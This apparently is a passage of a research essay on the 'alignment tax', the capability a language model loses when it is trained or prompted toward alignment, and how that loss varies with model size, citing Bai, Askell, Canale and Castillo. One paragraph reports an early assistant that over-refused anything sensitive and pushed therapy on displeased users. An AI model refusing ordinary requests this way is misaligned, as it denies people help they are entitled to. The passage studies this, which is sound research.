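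Training can make a model forget things, but a prompt can't, because it leaves the model's parameters unchanged. In 2022, the developers of InstructGPT trained versions of GPT-3 with reinforcement learning on human preferences and found that performance fell on some public language tests. As Canale recounts, they greatly reduced the losses by mixing in updates from pretraining, so that training on ordinary text prediction continued alongside the reinforcement learning. Some of their models had more than 52 billion parameters, which counts against the idea that size alone removes the alignment tax.

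Bai and colleagues trained models of the same seven sizes with reinforcement learning, without mixing in pretraining data. They averaged accuracy over seven tests of knowledge, common sense and story completion. When the models answered without worked examples, training severely reduced the average accuracy of the small ones and improved that of the two largest. The large models scored higher after training on every test except TriviaQA, including Lambada, where the prompt had slightly lowered accuracy at every size.

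| Method | Test | Small models | 13B and 52B models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt (Askell and colleagues) | Programming | Loss | Gain |
| Prompt (Askell and colleagues) | Lambada | Small loss | Small loss |
| Reinforcement learning (Bai and colleagues) | Average of seven tests, no worked examples | Severe loss | Gain |
| Reinforcement learning (Bai and colleagues) | Programming | Loss | Modest gain |

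The two papers have many authors in common, cover the same range of model sizes and prepare models for programming in the same way, so the second is not an independent replication of the first. It extends the first paper's work to a new alignment method.

### Did the large models become more capable?

The bonus may come from understanding the question better. When Bai and colleagues put worked examples in the prompt, their large policies did about as well as the models they were trained from. Worked examples show a model what kind of answer to give, and reinforcement learning may have taught the large policies the same thing. If training had added knowledge or reasoning ability, some of the gain should have remained when both models were given examples.

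The programming results are consistent with this. The human feedback contained hardly any code, so it could not have taught the policies much about programming. The 52B policy still beat its starting model on HumanEval, with either one or 100 attempts per problem. This held even after Bai and colleagues chose the best sampling settings for each model. But a starting model with a couple of code examples in its prompt did slightly better than the trained policy.

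An alignment tax can be misleading in the same way. Reinforcement learning narrows the range of replies a policy writes, so the trained policy may rarely give an answer in the form that a rigid test requires. Bai and colleagues found that their trained policies were less than a tenth as likely as the starting models to complete phrases such as "The CEO was a" with a gendered term, which made one of their bias tests unreliable. A policy can score lower on such a test without losing any knowledge. Retesting it with worked examples, or in several formats, would show how much of the loss was real.

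The feedback may also have suited the larger policies better, because almost all of it concerned replies written by 52B models. Small policies wrote different kinds of replies, which the reward models had learned less about how to score. Training was also less stable for small policies. Bai and colleagues left out the 3B programming model for this reason, so their HumanEval results show only that the change from tax to bonus occurs between 810 million and 13 billion parameters.

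Model size itself could still plausibly matter. Bai and colleagues cite earlier work showing that larger models are much less prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which learning one task makes a model lose its ability at another. They expect this to explain part of their result.

### Comparing taxes at equal alignment

Suppose we train a small and a large policy for 1,000 steps. The small one gives harmless replies 90% of the time and loses three points on a capability test. The large one gives them 84% of the time and loses one point. If we trained the large policy until it also reached 90%, it might lose three points as well. Its smaller tax after 1,000 steps would then be due to weaker steering. This is a realistic worry because the larger policy in Gao and colleagues' experiment moved less from its starting point in the same number of steps.

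The tax also tends to grow as training continues. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) found that models lost more of their existing capabilities as their reward rose. Averaging each parameter's values from before and after reinforcement learning can reduce this loss of capability. It also undoes some of the steering, so the useful comparison is how much capability remains at a given reward.

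Equal alignment can mean an equal final level or an equal gain. Bai and colleagues found that reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence for much of training. When the same reward models trained and scored all the policies, the lines for different sizes were roughly parallel. To see why this matters, suppose that

reward = starting reward + 0.5 × √KL

A small policy that starts at a reward of 0 needs a KL divergence of 16 to reach a reward of 2, while a large policy that starts at 1 needs only 4. If forgetting increases with KL divergence, the large policy has a smaller alignment tax at equal final reward because it started closer to that reward. For an equal gain of 1, both policies need a divergence of 4, so a smaller tax for the large policy would show that it forgets less at the same divergence. A developer choosing between the two models would want the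 comparison at equal final reward, while a researcher studying the effect of size would want both.

Unequal alignment probably doesn't explain Askell and colleagues' results. When they gave their models toxic text to continue, the alignment prompt reduced toxicity more in the larger models, which also did better on the programming tests. Bai and colleagues found that training improved large models' scores on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, and more so as size increased. However, neither paper plots capability at a fixed level of alignment, so the size of the tax for equally aligned models remains unknown.

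Equal losses in percentage points can also differ in how serious they are. Canale suggests converting a loss into the training compute needed to make it up. Suppose that quadrupling a small model's parameters raises its score by six points, but quadrupling a large model's raises it by only two. If score rises steadily with the logarithm of size, the small model has to be about 26% larger to make up a one-point loss, while the large one has to be twice as large. Measured in compute, a one-point tax would then be much larger for the large model.

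### How much training does a correction take?

Canale's experiment on Qwen2.5 models, a preregistered pilot reported in a single-author preprint, compares sizes at a fixed level of alignment, but it measures how much training a model needs to get there. Canale calls this the alignment burden and models it as

B(N) = a × N^α

where N is the number of parameters, a is a constant, and the exponent α determines how quickly the compute needed for a correction grows with size. Training stopped once a model had met its target at two checkpoints in a row. The targets were at most 10% false answers, at most 5% risky answers to questions about the model's own inclinations, and at most 55% agreement with a user's stated view, where 50% was the reference level.

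| Fault | Exponent for compute | Compute for a model ten times larger | Training examples for a model ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 | 0.9 times | 0.09 times |
| Risky dispositions | 0.48 | 3.0 times | 0.30 times |
| Sycophancy | 0.89 | 7.8 times | 0.78 times |
| Break-even | 1 | 10 times | 1 time |

(The figure of 1.2 times given earlier for false answers comes from an exploratory analysis that didn't require a second successful checkpoint.)

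A correction can take more compute in a larger model even when the exponent is below 1. Each training example takes about ten times as much compute in a model ten times larger. With an exponent of 0.48, the larger model needs only 30% as many examples, so the total compute triples. If the developer's compute budget for alignment also grew tenfold, the correction would take up 30% as large a share of it as before. With an exponent above 1, that share would grow.

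The break-even exponent of 1 therefore depends on how the alignment budget grows. Developers who follow the usual rule for efficient pretraining increase training text in proportion to the number of parameters, so pretraining compute grows with the square of model size. If the alignment budget grew at the same rate, the break-even exponent would be 2, and all three corrections would take up a shrinking share of the budget as models grow.

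The result for sycophancy is inconclusive because its interval, adjusted for the number of analyses, runs from 0.52 to 1.27 and so includes 1. Including the two extra runs at 72 billion parameters lowered the estimate to 0.83, but the interval still included 1. Before the models were corrected for sycophancy, their agreement with the user rose from 61% in the smallest to 96% in the largest. The larger models therefore had much more to correct, but the number of examples they needed didn't clearly rise.

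The advantage of size may also disappear as models grow. When Canale fitted only the models with at least 3 billion parameters, the exponent for risky dispositions rose from 0.48 to 0.71. The exponent for false answers reached 0.63 when the fit started at 7 billion parameters. Curved fits put both exponents near 1 at 72 billion, though with wide margins of error. In a second model family, Qwen3 (0.6 to 14 billion parameters), the exponents were −0.53 for false answers and 0.30 for risky dispositions. Leaving out the smallest model raised the exponent for risky dispositions to 0.85.

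Canale also analysed public data on a different problem, protecting text classifiers against strings of characters designed to fool them. The classifiers came from the Pythia family and ranged from about 8 million to 2.6 billion parameters. The compute needed to reduce the success rate of attacks on a spam filter to 10% grew with an exponent of 0.60, but fell from about 0.3% to 0.03% as a share of pretraining compute. The smaller classifiers had trained for up to 60 rounds, compared with 5 for the largest, which probably makes size look more helpful than it is.

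### Why effort is different from lost capability

Canale's exponents don't measure the alignment tax, because the amount of training a correction takes is not a reliable measure of the damage it does. They also leave out the work of finding faults and checking corrections, and evaluation alone took 45% to 71% of the computing time for models with 3 billion parameters or more.

The pilot contains some evidence about the tax. A checkpoint counted as a success only if the model's MMLU accuracy had fallen by no more than two points from its starting value. In the first run at each size, the 0.5B model lost accuracy as training corrected it, but the models with 1.5B parameters or more did not. This is close to the comparison we want, because training continued until each model reached the same target, if it could.

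Canale puts the boundary between tax and bonus in Bai and colleagues' results at about 10 billion parameters, much higher than in the pilot. The two experiments differ in too many ways to say why. Training small adapters on two-choice questions, as Canale did, should disturb a model much less than reinforcement learning on whole conversations. The Qwen models are also several years newer and were trained on far more text.

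The MMLU check is also fairly coarse. It uses 500 questions, so a two-point change is ten questions. If a model's answers switched at random between right and wrong on 5% of them, the standard error of the change would be one point. A real tax of one point could easily go unnoticed, as could a one-point difference between two model sizes.

### Does each attribute have its own tax?

Bai and colleagues averaged capability scores for policies trained to be both helpful and harmless. A policy might lose accuracy mainly because of harmlessness training, for example by becoming too cautious to answer, but the average wouldn't reveal that cause. Separating the effects of helpfulness and harmlessness training would require training one policy for each attribute at every model size and giving them all the same capability tests.

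An early version of Bai and colleagues' assistant shows how unequal the costs might be. It often gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, and recommended therapy or professional help to people who expressed any displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had over-optimised for harmlessness and trained too little for helpfulness. Once the policy had learned to refuse, it gained little from further harmlessness training. They partly solved the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

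Training on one attribute can also improve another. In Canale's pilot, averaged over model sizes, training against false answers reduced risky answers by 16 percentage points, and training against risky answers reduced false ones by 14. Training against sycophancy had almost no effect on either. Adding up separate alignment taxes for correcting false and risky answers would therefore overstate the tax for correcting both together. These averages don't show whether the benefit changes with model size.

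In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring what a model loses when an attribute is strengthened. Their model, Mancelle-3B, has a separate channel for steering. During pretraining, this channel indicates which of 844 features are present or absent in the text the model is about to predict. The model learns to rely on these signals, and users can later set them to control what it writes.

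To test the model, Castillo and colleagues chose 100 concepts and asked for each to appear in replies to ten instructions. A language model rated every reply from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, fluency and following the instruction. They tried steering methods with adjustable strength at 12 settings and plotted the concept score against the harmonic mean of the other two ratings. Readers can use the plot to compare the quality of two methods at the same concept score, a comparison at equal alignment that the older studies lack. One rival method, which adds a fixed vector to the activations of Pythia 2.8B, came close to Mancelle's concept score only at strengths where its text quality collapsed.

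The design may also have reduced general capability. Mancelle-3B scored 35.0% on MMLU, compared with 38.6% for a version of Pythia 2.8B trained on similar conversations. It was 4.6 points behind on easy science questions and 1.2 behind on HumanEval, but one point ahead on harder science questions. Castillo and colleagues attribute the deficit to repeating the same pretraining text nearly ten times. If they are right, a model trained on a larger dataset could avoid it. However, the steering was hard to undo. When an attacker added text to the instruction to suppress the concept, Mancelle-3B kept 92% of its concept score, while a prompted Qwen 2.5 model of about the same size kept 26%.

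The plotted scores combine all the concepts, so they don't show whether steering one concept lowers quality more than steering another. Castillo and colleagues also trained a model with about 400 million parameters, but it used 2,074 features instead of 844. Comparing it with the larger model would mix the effect of size with that of a different control system.

### What a smaller tax could mean for humour

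The alignment tax measures how much capability a model loses when steered, not how much of the target attribute it shows. Suppose a small policy loses three points of capability when steered and a large one loses none. The large policy might score 20 points higher than the small one on humour and five points higher on harmlessness, or the other way round, and the tax would be the same. The large policy could also lose no capability when steered towards humour and still be no funnier than the small one.

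A smaller alignment tax could still indirectly help humour more than harmlessness. In the earlier example of rare jokes, steering towards humour required a KL divergence of about 0.87, and steering towards harmlessness only 0.17. If a small policy loses four points of capability per unit of divergence and a large one loses one, the large policy would lose about 2.6 fewer points than the small one when steered towards humour, and about 0.5 fewer when steered towards harmlessness.

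| Policy | Loss from steering humour | Loss from steering harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.5 points | 0.7 points |
| Large | 0.9 points | 0.2 points |

A developer who accepts a loss of at most two points could steer both policies fully towards harmlessness, but only the large one fully towards humour. Humour would then appear to gain more from size, even if both policies responded to steering in the same way. This reasoning depends on capability falling in proportion to KL divergence, and at the same rate for every attribute. To test those assumptions, researchers would need to steer a small and a large policy towards each attribute separately, and measure both capability and KL divergence at several steering strengths.
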